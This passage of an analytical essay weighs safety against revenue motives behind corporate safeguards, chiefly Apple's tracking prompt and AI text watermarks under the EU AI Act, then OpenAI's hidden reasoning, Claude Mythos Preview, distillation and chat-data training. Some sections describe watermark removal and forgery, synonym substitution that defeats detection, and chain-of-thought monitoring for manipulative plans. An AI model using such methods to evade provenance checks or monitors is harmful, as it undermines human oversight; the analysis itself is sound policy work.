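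Companies may also keep a safety feature to avoid bad publicity, because removing a safeguard attracts more attention than never having had one. Suppose a company would save $5 million a year by removing a feature but expects the bad publicity to cost $20 million. It will keep the feature even if nobody there believes in it.

### What happened just before?

If a law requires a safeguard, a company will add it whether or not it cares about safety, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. What the company did before the law, or does beyond what the law requires, is better evidence of its motive.

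Apple announced its prompt in June 2020. EU law already required consent for this kind of tracking, but no law required Apple to add its own question. Apple postponed the launch to give developers time to prepare. So far, it seems to have acted more on its own initiative than under pressure.

The timing of Apple's consent prompt for its own ads looks different. French advertising associations complained about Apple's plans in October 2020. In March 2021, the French regulator refused to block the launch but left open whether Apple applied the same rules to itself, according to Clubic's *La cour d'appel de Paris refuse qu'Apple écarte ses adversaires du procès* (2026). Apple began asking users to consent to its own ads in September 2021.

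The order of events supports a critic's claim that Apple acted because a regulator was watching. But Apple releases a major version of its phone software every fall, and the next one came in September 2021, so a change planned all along for that release would have arrived on the same day. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to know when Apple's engineers started work on the change.

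A company that adds a safeguard a week after a scandal may be protecting its reputation, or it may have just learned that the danger was real. The second explanation is much harder to believe if the company had received private warnings about the danger for two years, so the date of the first warning matters more than the date of the scandal.

A company that sincerely cares about safety can also have a good reason to wait for a law, because it may lose customers if it goes first, as the two companies in the earlier watermark example might. Waiting is therefore weak evidence of indifference to safety if acting alone would have been expensive, and stronger evidence if acting early would have cost almost nothing.

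### What did people write and say at the time?

Documents written before a decision can be the most direct evidence on the two questions, but only if they show what would have changed people's minds. Suppose that 80 of every 100 features built for revenue have a memo that forecasts income. Finance departments ask about income for every project, so perhaps 50 of every 100 features built for safety have one too. Finding such a memo would then multiply the odds of a revenue motive over a safety motive by only 1.6. An instruction to cancel the feature if the forecast fell below a target would be much stronger evidence, because it shows what the company would have done without the revenue.

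People who leak documents usually have a view about the decision and choose what to leak accordingly, so leaked documents aren't a random sample. Companies also train employees to write with a future lawsuit in mind, so documents that express concern for the public may reflect legal advice rather than a safety motive.

Witnesses have interests too. An engineer may want to be remembered for a worthy invention, and a former employee may have left on bad terms. A statement is more believable when it hurts the person making it. If an executive who approved a safeguard admits that it was mostly about money, that is stronger evidence than the same claim from a competitor.

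Even a company's apparent admission of a business motive depends on the setting. Apple told the German authority that its prompt protects privacy and also helps it compete as a company with a high level of data protection. In France, it argued that the prompt met a market demand and had created a new way for companies to compete. Benefits to competition can help justify a restriction in a competition case, so Apple had reason to emphasize this motive to regulators, just as it has reason to emphasize privacy to customers.

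The complainants in these cases have more obvious interests. MediaLaws notes that the Italian investigation followed a complaint from Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising. French advertising associations started the case in France. Their figures may still be accurate, but they would have complained about a restriction this costly even if Apple's motives had been pure.

The most plausible explanation for Apple's launch of the prompt is a mix of privacy and business motives. The prompt gave people real control over tracking, as even the regulators who fined Apple accept, and Apple expected its reputation for privacy to attract customers. Either reason alone might well have been enough. Privacy is a much weaker explanation for Apple's decisions to run its own ads without a consent prompt at first and to decline the CNIL's small change. Those decisions did little for users and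 gave Apple an advantage over the companies it competes with for advertising.

In September 2026, a former director at a UK competition regulator filed a $2.7 billion class action that directly accuses Apple of launching the prompt to disadvantage developers and benefit itself, according to AppleInsider's *Apple sued over App Tracking Transparency in $2.7 billion class action* (2026). If the case goes ahead, Apple may have to hand over internal documents from before the launch. In France, Apple is appealing the fine. In April 2026, the Paris court of appeal rejected Apple's attempt to exclude the advertising associations from the case, but it has yet to hear the main arguments. The court could uphold or cancel the fine without deciding why Apple launched the prompt.

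## What the record of text watermarks shows

EU law has required AI companies to watermark text since August 2, 2026, which gives them a third possible reason to do it, besides safety and revenue. Anthropic announced its watermark that month. OpenAI, which never released the watermark Aaronson designed, introduced a different one in October. Google had already been marking Gemini's text since 2024.

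Even a cynical company obeys the law, so the useful evidence is what each company did before the law took effect and where it now does more or less than the law requires.

### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the systems' text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect that AI produced them. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, this requirement also binds companies outside the EU if people use their output in the EU. For systems on the market before August 2, companies had until December 2, 2026 to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

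The duty leaves companies some room for choice. The Commission's guidelines exempt source code, text that only machines will read, and tools that only help with standard editing. The marks need to be only as reliable as is technically feasible, and Desmarais reports in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.'s New Rules* that the law sets no clear benchmark for how well they should work. A company can therefore put rather little effort into its watermark and still argue that it complies.

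The EU transparency code sets out one accepted way to comply. The European Commission published the final version on June 10 (*Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice*, 2026). By its count, about 190 organizations had signed by the end of July and 266 by November 18. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all signed the section on marking. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show regulators that its own methods are adequate. Signing is therefore weak evidence that a company cares about the public, since a company that only wanted less legal trouble would sign too.

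Signatories to the code must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens and offer a free detector that keeps no copy of what people submit, according to PPC Land. But the code reserves watermark detection in free-form text for specialists because it is less reliable than other methods, according to the Portuguese law firm PLMJ.

By February 2, 2027, signatories must also make their detectors work together. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, points out that anyone checking a text now has to try each company's system in turn, which increases the chance of a false positive. If three detectors each independently flag 1 percent of human writing by mistake, running all three will wrongly flag about 3 percent (1 − 0.99³). The code allows companies to adopt a shared standard for passing queries to the right detector, or to put a public signpost in the content that shows which detector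 to use.

California's transparency law took effect the same week, but it covers only images, video and audio. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg concludes that the law isn't the reason for Claude's text watermark.

### What a company that cared only about money would do

In the earlier example, two companies each earned 100, and each could gain up to 5 by leaving its text unmarked while its rival marked everything. Suppose a quarter of a company's sales are in the EU and the fine is 3 percent of its income:

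| Text the company marks | Gain from unmarked text | Fine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| Only in the EU | 3.75 | 0 | +3.75 |
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If this company cared only about sales and fines, it would mark its text in the EU and nowhere else. But if treating EU customers differently cost as much as 4, and the company was unwilling to break the law, it would mark all its text.

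A company would also watermark its text worldwide if it expected the watermark to bring in money, for instance by exposing rivals that copy its model. So worldwide marking could be motivated by safety, revenue or convenience. Marking only in the EU is easier to interpret because it is hard to reconcile with the revenue claim.

### What the three companies have released

| | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
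|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2024 | Models launched since August 2, 2026, then older ones | October 2026 |
| Payload | None in the published method | No user information, according to Anthropic | No user information, according to OpenAI |
| Who can test text | A restricted group | Approved organizations | Approved researchers and expert organizations |
| Where text carries the mark | No announced regional limit | Worldwide | By default only in the EU |
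| Opt-out | None offered | None offered, but some settings weaken the mark in older models | Developers get the mark only if they turn it on |
| Stated use against resale or distillation | None | None | None |

The code requires detection to be free as a rule, so signatories have little room to sell access to a detector.

Google announced the watermark for Gemini's text in May 2024 and open-sourced the method that October. ASCII.jp's *AIが書いた文章はバレるのか？* (2026) describes the original purpose as helping people check where content came from and limiting abuses such as disinformation. In August 2026, a Google employee confirmed that text generated through Gemini's API, the interface that lets other software call the model, is also watermarked. Google opened a detector to the public in October 2026, but it covers only images, video and audio, not text.

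Anthropic now lists 19 Claude models that mark their text, including many released before August. The mark applies in all of its products and when customers reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. In August, the company promised a detection API soon. By early December, it was available only as a private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organizations and EU civil society groups can apply for access, as can some businesses that need to check their own Claude output to meet their legal obligations. Aaronson had understood in August that anyone would be able to use the API, and Anthropic says it plans to expand access.

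OpenAI announced its watermark, textGrain, on October 5. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company planned to mark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex by default in the EU over the following weeks. That schedule fits the December 2 deadline. Elsewhere, ChatGPT's text stays unmarked by default. Developers anywhere can turn on the mark for some models, but it is off by default. OpenAI also plans to release textGrain as open source.

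### The six tests

| Test | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Risked losing users to rivals that didn't mark text | Marks text outside the EU, but limiting it by region might cost more | Limits the default to the EU, where the law applies |
| Fit | The public can't test text | More kinds of organizations can apply to test text | Only approved researchers and experts can test text |
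| Equal treatment | Marks text for consumers and developers | Marks text for consumers, developers and cloud customers | Marks text for EU consumers but lets developers choose |
| Persistence | Kept the mark for two years while its main rivals had none | Kept the mark after complaints, though EU law required it there | Withheld its first watermark, and the second is too new to judge |
| Timing | Two years before the duty | When the duty began | Between the start of the duty and the deadline for existing systems |
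| Documents and testimony | Published a safety purpose, which no leaked documents confirm or contradict | Gives legal compliance as the main reason | Leaked surveys and Aaronson's account point to fear of losing users |

The companies differ most clearly in timing and cost. Equal treatment is less informative, because OpenAI has a legal reason to treat developers differently. A business that builds OpenAI's model into its own branded product may count as the provider under EU law and have its own duty to mark AI-generated text. OpenAI says the option lets these customers decide how watermarking fits their obligations.

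### Who acted before the duty

The evidence of a safety motive is strongest for Google. In 2024, it took the risk that had kept OpenAI from watermarking its text, and a company that only wanted to comply with the law could have waited two more years. If companies with a safety motive are twice as likely as others to act this early, someone who thought Google was 50 percent likely to have one should raise that estimate to 67 percent.

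The ratio could easily be lower. The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, less than three months after Google's announcement, so Google could anticipate the duty. Google also earns most of its money from advertising, so it had less to lose than a company that depends on chatbot subscriptions. It may also have wanted to filter its own training data, but that wouldn't explain why it announced the watermark and published the method.

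Google's statements also give little support to the theory that big companies wanted a marking rule to burden their rivals. When Google signed the code, it said it was worried that more rules could undermine Europe's competitiveness, according to Search Engine Journal. But a company can say that while lobbying for rules that suit it.

Anthropic does worse on timing. It knew about text watermarks early, because Aaronson gave a talk there about his scheme. From October 2024 it could have used Google's code, which Google describes as ready for production. Anthropic would not have been the first to take the commercial risk, because Gemini's text was already watermarked. It still waited until the law applied. Perhaps its leaders thought the public benefit was small, feared losing customers or had more urgent work. None of these explanations suggests that they considered a text watermark an important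 safety feature.

Anthropic's explanation is consistent with this. The company says it is watermarking Claude's text to comply with the AI Act, and its help page adds that it wants to support transparency. Because Anthropic is known for its concern with safety, saying that the law requires watermarks is a modest claim, and more believable than saying it acted on principle. Barnes & Thornburg also note that Anthropic first disclosed the change on a help page instead of announcing it as a product feature, and a company looking for credit would probably have publicized it more.

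Anthropic's main stated reason for watermarking Claude isn't protective, which is a problem for critics who call the watermark a pretext. They would have to show that Anthropic would have watermarked Claude for the revenue even without the law. The evidence suggests it wouldn't have, since it could have done so in 2024 and didn't.

OpenAI also waited, although it had a finished watermark in 2023. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) presents textGrain as a response to the AI Act and calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. The company supported the new rules and says it helped develop the code. One would expect this from a company facing the collective-action problem.

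### Why Claude's watermark is worldwide

Anthropic says it marks text everywhere because it doesn't "yet have a durable way to scope it by region". *Provenance, Not Proof*, a United Nations University commentary on the announcement, calls the worldwide scope "a choice, not a legal obligation" and suggests a practical reason for it, that one system is simpler and cheaper to maintain than two.

Some people doubt that the law leaves Anthropic this choice. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka at first wondered why Anthropic couldn't mark text only for EU users. Someone replied that a company can't know where its text will end up. A customer in São Paulo might use Claude to write a report that a client in Paris reads. The AI Act covers companies outside the EU if their output is used in the EU, so on a strict reading, marking only EU customers' text may not be enough.

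OpenAI's plan shows that a company can at least set a regional default for a chatbot, but not that Anthropic could do the same for all its products. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses and developers, many of whom reach Claude through other companies' cloud services and serve customers in several countries. OpenAI avoided this problem by letting developers decide.

The worldwide scope is therefore only weak evidence of a safety motive. In the example's terms, it would be strong evidence if Anthropic could limit the mark to the EU for 1 and gave up 3.75 by not doing so. Nobody outside the company knows the real figures. Anthropic says it will keep evaluating other approaches, so a better test may come later. If the company finds a durable way to limit the mark to the EU and still marks text everywhere, convenience will no longer explain the decision.

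The cost-limit claim explains the scope of OpenAI's watermarking well. The company's regional default leaves most users' text unmarked, as the example predicts for a company that wants to comply while losing as few sales as possible. OpenAI says instead that the regional approach leaves room to learn from real use, and that it wants to "give people a choice" where possible, in posts reproduced in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI To Add Invisible Watermarks To Text Generated By ChatGPT And Codex* (2026). A company that sincerely doubted the value of watermarks might make the same decision. But OpenAI's leaked surveys show that it had worried about losing users to a rival that didn't watermark its text, so it would be surprising if that worry had no influence this time.

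### Who gets to check

Aaronson called Google's decision to mark Gemini's text admirable but complained that restricted access to the detector made the mark of limited use to his fellow academics. A teacher who can't run the detector gains nothing from the mark. Until 2026 the restriction was Google's own choice, and it counts against Google on the fit test. The code now allows the same restriction, so keeping it is weaker evidence of Google's motives.

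The detector's error rates are a good reason for caution. OpenAI set it to flag about 1 percent of unmarked passages by mistake, so a university that used it on 100,000 honest essays would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them. A stricter threshold would reduce these false flags but miss more marked text. In OpenAI's tests on answers to psychology questions, the detector caught about 80 percent of marked 200-token passages and 95 percent of marked 400-token passages. In another test on 400-token passages, replacing a tenth of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92 to 66 percent, and replacing a quarter cut it to 17 percent.

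A public detector would also help people who want to remove the mark. Alex Cui, whose company GPTZero sells a competing kind of detector, makes this argument in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code*. But secrecy gives only partial protection. The United Nations University commentary describes how researchers at ETH Zurich learned enough from a watermarked model's API to remove its mark or forge it on human writing. They succeeded more than 80 percent of the time, for less than $50.

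Restricting access to the detector creates a different danger for people who are accused. Simon Cole, who studies forensic science at the University of California, Irvine, told the campus newspaper, New University, that they might be unable to repeat the test or examine the detector. He said courts should demand independent evidence of the detector's accuracy, and that companies may resist by citing trade secrets (*New AI watermarks blur the line on who wrote what*, 2026).

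Restricted access also benefits a company that fears losing customers, since most teachers and clients can't check the work they receive. OpenAI lets anyone verify its images and audio but not its text. It could justify this by saying that text detection is less reliable, though a cynic would reply that students are more likely to cancel their subscriptions over a flagged essay than a flagged picture. Records of who asked for the specialists-only rule when the code was drafted, and why, would help show which concern mattered more.

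### How strong OpenAI made its mark

textGrain lets the developer decide how strong the watermark should be. The software uses the secret key to sort the possible next tokens into groups. It then prepares several versions of the group probabilities, each of which favors a different group, and uses the key to choose one. The versions average out to the model's original probabilities.

In a simplified example, two groups of tokens each have a probability of 50 percent. One version raises the first group to 80 percent and lowers the second to 20, and the other version does the reverse. Each group still comes up half the time in the long run, but a detector with the key can identify which group was favored at each step. In 100 marked tokens, about 80 should come from the favored group, compared with about 50 in human writing. The standard deviation for human writing is 5 tokens, so this gap of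 30 is six standard deviations. With a 60-40 split, the gap would be only two standard deviations.

A weaker mark leaves more of each choice to chance, which keeps the model's answers varied when people repeat a prompt. Xiang Li, a coauthor of the technical report on textGrain, told Desmarais that developers can budget this unpredictability like money. However, the mathematical analysis *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) finds that textGrain's design makes the watermark harder to detect. OpenAI says that textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but Rijo notes that the company gave no figures for the comparison.

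A company that wanted to satisfy the law while helping its users avoid detection would choose a weak mark, but so would a company that cared about varied answers. The fit test can't separate these two motives by the strength of the mark alone. OpenAI's choice would be better evidence of its motives if the company published the settings it considered, how well the detector worked at each one, and why it chose the one it did.

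### Could the watermarks be there to catch copying?

Anthropic promises that the mark and key hold no user information. If that is true, Anthropic can't use the mark to identify which account resold access to Claude. But it could still use the mark for another commercial purpose, to help show that a rival trained a model on Claude's answers. That test doesn't need an account number, and it has worked with SynthID-Text, the method behind Claude's mark.

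A rival that wants to copy a model by distillation needs a huge number of its answers and would normally collect them through the API. OpenAI leaves the watermark off in its API unless the customer turns it on, which a copier has no reason to do. The textGrain rollout is therefore poorly designed for catching distillation, and that counts against the revenue claim.

Google and Anthropic mark API text. A company worried about copying would do this, but so would a company that applied one rule to all its products. In six of Anthropic's older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how the model chooses among likely words, and a copier could change those settings too.

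Claude's coding tool uses the same watermark as Anthropic's other Claude products, although the mark is weaker in code. If Anthropic had developed a special watermark to make code easier to trace, that would have supported the revenue claim, because rivals are eager to copy a model's coding ability and EU law doesn't require companies to mark code.

### What an audit could confirm

Several important claims still rest only on the companies' word. Outsiders can't confirm that Claude's mark and key hold no user information, that OpenAI's mark doesn't identify an account, that Anthropic has no durable way to limit its mark by region, or that nobody uses the detectors against resellers and rivals. The law firm ArentFox Schiff points out in *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* that outsiders can't independently confirm even a single detection result, because only the company has the key.

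An auditor could start by counting the keys. A company that uses a separate key for each of its million customers will have a million keys. A few keys would be no cause for alarm, since Meta's method alternates between two. A company might also change its key regularly, and Brian Slesinsky, one of Aaronson's readers, noticed that the detector could then estimate when the model wrote a text. Twelve monthly keys would carry less than 4 bits of information, and picking out one account in a million takes about 20.

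The auditor could then generate long passages from several hundred accounts and test them all with the same key. If the detector finds the mark at the same rate in every account's text, the company hasn't replaced the shared key with a separate key for each account. It could still be adding a second, hidden mark, so the auditor would also have to inspect the software that chooses the tokens.

The company's conversation logs also matter, because a watermark can help to identify someone even if it carries no user information. If the police found Claude's mark in an anonymous threat, they would know which company to approach. If Anthropic still had the conversation, it might be able to find the account by searching for the text. An audit could establish how long the company keeps conversations and who can search them.

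Records of detector use would be the best evidence on the revenue claim. The claim would look weak if nearly all tests came from schools, newsrooms and regulators, and much stronger if the company's own staff ran most of them on the output of rival models. The code's privacy rule makes this harder to check, because signatories are not allowed to keep the text that outsiders submit. But an auditor could still learn a lot from a count of tests by type of user, and the company could keep fuller records of its own staff's tests.

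## What the same tests show for other safety measures

Since August 2026, EU law has made it hard to infer a company's motives from its text watermark. No law required any of the five decisions below, so each company's own reasons matter more. Four of the five are Anthropic's, so they are a poor basis for ranking companies but a good way to test one that presents itself as putting safety first.

### Why OpenAI hides its models' reasoning

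In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out a long "chain of thought" before it answers. Users see only a model-written summary of it. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) lists user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought as factors in this choice.

The safety argument for hiding the chain of thought starts from the hope that OpenAI can read a model's reasoning and catch plans to manipulate a user. This works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI can't train the chain of thought to follow its policies or to please users. The raw text may then contain things that OpenAI doesn't want its product to tell people, so the company hides the text from users.

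The competitive argument for hiding o1's reasoning is simpler. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74 percent of a qualifying exam for the US Math Olympiad, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12 percent. A rival that could read o1's reasoning could train its own model to imitate it.

On the fit test, monitoring explains only part of the decision. It explains why OpenAI needs to read the raw text and shouldn't polish it, but OpenAI could monitor the text just as well if users could read it too. Perhaps users would complain about ugly reasoning, and OpenAI would be tempted to train it away. That concern is real, though a warning label might be enough to address it. Competition better explains why OpenAI hides the text from every user, because any rival can sign up as a user.

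OpenAI also reports that o1 was safer than GPT-4o. On a set of difficult cases that included attempts to trick the model, o1 gave safe answers 93 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for GPT-4o. But OpenAI attributes such gains to the model's ability to reason about safety rules, which doesn't depend on hiding the reasoning.

The documents test is more favorable to OpenAI. The company listed competitive advantage in the same sentence as safety, which it probably would not have done if safety were a pretext. OpenAI also kept working on monitoring. Its later reasoning models still gave users summaries through 2025, but in December of that year OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced tests of how well monitoring works. It reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and answers.

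OpenAI's interest in monitoring therefore looks sincere, but the commercial reason was probably enough on its own to keep the text from users. One useful clue would be how freely OpenAI lets independent researchers read the raw text under a confidentiality agreement. Such access would reveal very little to rivals and would let the researchers check whether the summaries are accurate.

### Was Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous to sell?

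On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the public because of its hacking ability. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it let selected organizations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. The first group included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) calls this approach differential access and urges governments to treat the model's abilities as a national security risk.

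The restriction also had commercial benefits. It drew attention to Anthropic's technology and put the company in close contact with some of the world's richest customers. The AI critic Gary Marcus quotes a skeptic who complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model and that Anthropic was "planting seeds in the hype garden" (*What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*), but Marcus stressed that AI can do harm without being generally intelligent. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had made an alarmed video about the model, later put the chance that its abilities had been overstated at "50/50" (*Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*).

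OpenAI had faced similar suspicions in 2019 over the text generator it called too dangerous to release. Outsiders had much more evidence about Claude Mythos Preview. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model and found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

The most thorough public review is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It separates two skills an attacker needs: finding a flaw in software and writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in.

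For exploits, Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks into a single scale and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. It was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the trend. Some skeptics had seen little difference between the two models. Epoch explains that some tests had used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and that both models scored close to the maximum on several others.

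The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 notable organizations, publicly recorded serious flaws were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so they may have found more mostly because they searched more. The security startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In the heavily audited software curl, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new one's advantage is probably more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws matter.

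This refutes the simplest accusation, that Anthropic invented the danger. It is weaker evidence about motive, because a company seeking publicity would also prefer a real danger to publicize. Suppose that 90 of every 100 companies that restrict a model for safety have a dangerous model, compared with 60 of every 100 that restrict one for publicity. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so learning that the danger is real raises the probability of a safety motive from 50 to 60 percent.

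The cost test helps a little more. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Holding back a new model is therefore expensive, especially if a rival catches up during the delay. The credits are weaker evidence of sacrifice because running the model may cost Anthropic less than their face value, and an organization given $5 million of free use may become a paying customer.

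About two months later, on June 9, Anthropic began selling a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A critic could argue that the restriction was a two-month advertising campaign, but the timing would also fit a company that wanted to give defenders a head start and lifted the restriction once they had fixed the worst flaws and its safeguards were ready. It would help to know whether Anthropic set conditions in April for a wider release, and whether it had met them by June.

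Soon after that release, the US Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a model released the same week. Anthropic disabled both for all customers until the department lifted the restrictions (Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*). Because Anthropic was complying with an order, this second withdrawal is not evidence of its motives.

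When Anthropic filed a prospectus in October to sell shares to the public, it disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If Anthropic kept the delay quiet until then, publicity can't have been the purpose. But tighter security would also protect the company's most valuable property from theft, so the delay could still have been good business.

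### Stopping rivals from copying a model

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in January 2025.

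Anthropic's main stated reason for stopping competitors from distilling Claude is safety. It trains Claude to refuse to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and it thinks a copied model is unlikely to keep those safeguards. A foreign government could then use the copy for surveillance or hacking, and so could anyone else if the copy's developer published it. But Anthropic also complains that distillation gives competitors powerful abilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them.

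The commercial threat is serious. Yeni Şafak reports that by October, Moonshot was offering its Kimi K3.1 Pro model at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, and Anthropic had just cut its Opus prices by 20 percent.

Critics questioned where illicit distillation ends and standard practice begins (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic acknowledges that distillation is legitimate and that AI companies regularly use it on their own models. It objects to rivals using false accounts and breaking its terms.

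The equal-treatment test gives different results for the two halves of Anthropic's argument. Anthropic is poorly placed to object to training on someone else's work without permission. EMARKETER cites a report that Anthropic, Apple, Nvidia and Salesforce had trained models on thousands of YouTube videos without the creators' knowledge. That report doesn't weaken Anthropic's other objection, which is to spreading dangerous abilities without safeguards.

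The fit test is more useful. According to Anthropic, the three campaigns targeted reasoning, coding and the use of software tools, which it describes as Claude's most distinctive strengths. Customers pay for those abilities, but they can also be dangerous, since a model that writes good code can write good attacks. A company worried mainly about safeguards, though, would want to measure how many safeguards the copies had lost. It could send a thousand dangerous requests to Claude and to each suspected copy, then compare how often they refuse. In its announcement, Anthropic predicts that the copies will be less safe but includes no such comparison.

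Some of Anthropic's findings suggest that rivals value hidden reasoning. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and Moonshot later also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. This supports OpenAI's claim that hiding o1's chain of thought gave it a competitive advantage. It also shows that hiding the text doesn't stop rivals from looking for substitutes.

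Banning the copiers cost Anthropic little. Even at $1 per exchange, which is probably far too high, it would have lost $16 million, or about 0.1 percent of its revenue for the first half of 2026. Refusing to sell Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, must cost it much more. Anthropic gives national security as the reason. This refusal is better evidence of a motive beyond sales than the ban is, although it also makes it harder for Chinese rivals to study Claude.

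Anthropic traced the campaigns through internet addresses, payment methods and other account data. Watermarks can also help detect distillation, but Anthropic doesn't mention using one here. The detection systems it describes have a clear commercial use, whatever their safety benefit. Of the five measures, this one comes closest to fitting the revenue claim, but the public evidence so far can't show whether Anthropic would have built these systems for safety alone.

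### Training on users' chats

In August 2025, Anthropic asked users of its consumer plans to let it train models on their conversations and coding sessions. If they agreed, it would keep the data for five years instead of 30 days. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gives two reasons. The data would help the company's systems detect scams and abuse without flagging harmless conversations, and it would make future models better at coding, analysis and reasoning.

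Anthropic presented the change as a choice that users could reverse at any time, and said it would filter or obscure sensitive data and not sell any to third parties. Critics focused on the opt-out default. The law firm Goldfarb warned its clients in *Updates to Anthropic’s Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that Anthropic could use the data unless people opted out. EMARKETER called the change a sharp break with Anthropic's earlier practice of deleting chats within 30 days, and described it as part of an industry-wide scramble for training data.

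The safety reason fits part of the design. A detector needs training on ordinary conversations as well as harmful ones so that it doesn't flag a crime novelist as a criminal. A large sample of real chats helps with this, and five years of data could help Anthropic recognize forms of abuse that change slowly.

But Anthropic offered one setting for both purposes. A user who wanted to help catch scammers but didn't want to help build a better coding product had to accept or refuse both. A company that cared mainly about the safety systems could have added a second setting that let users share data only for those systems. More people might have agreed to that, since the users in Zou's survey preferred that companies not train on their conversations.

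The equal treatment test also points toward a business motive. The new terms didn't apply to companies, government agencies or developers who use Claude through its API. Scammers can use the API too, so Anthropic would have had reason to include it if the goal was to learn about abuse. Anthropic may have had to exclude these customers because they handle other people's confidential data and often negotiate their own contracts. But they also bring in most of its revenue, and many would leave if Anthropic trained on their files.

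Anthropic acknowledged both motives but has not disclosed how much each one mattered. Safety would look like a minor reason if nine-tenths of the data went into training better coding models. It would look much more important if Anthropic had first proposed the change to improve its abuse detectors and only later added model training as a use. An outside auditor could check how the data was used and which purpose came first.

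A company can also lose customers by keeping data. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, October 2026) lists "data retention issues" with Fable among the possible reasons for Anthropic's slower growth that summer. If Anthropic is losing sales by keeping that data for safety, the policy would be better evidence of a safety motive than the 2025 terms, which gave the company data it could use to build better products.

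### Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon

In early 2026, the US Department of Defense wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to two uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. After talks failed in February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which keeps its products out of defense work. The government also canceled a $200 million contract, according to Minevich's *Anthropic just sued the Pentagon* (2026).

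Anthropic sued in March. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* (2026) lists the damage that its executives described to the court:

| What was at stake | Amount | Status in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing and expected Defense Department contracts | More than $150 million a year | Loss expected immediately |
| Future revenue through a partner that chose a rival's model | More than $100 million | Lost |
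| Deals with financial institutions | About $180 million | Negotiations disrupted |
| One customer's contract | $15 million | Paused |
| A financial technology company's contract | $10 million | Cut to $5 million |
| Anthropic's total revenue for 2026 | Multiple billions of dollars | Possible loss |

These amounts overlap and mix annual revenue with future deals, so they can't simply be added up. Anthropic also had a reason to emphasize the damage, since it wanted the court to block the government's action.

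Anthropic had investors to reassure when it filed its prospectus in October. Mint reports that government contracts supplied less than 1 percent of its revenue. Mowshowitz thought the document played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Even so, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases.

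The worst fears about the dispute didn't come true. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. The number of customers who had spent at least $100,000 in the past year grew from just over 950 to more than 11,900 by September. The $150 million a year in defense contracts is less than half a percent of revenue at the pace of early 2026. But Anthropic might have grown even faster without the dispute.

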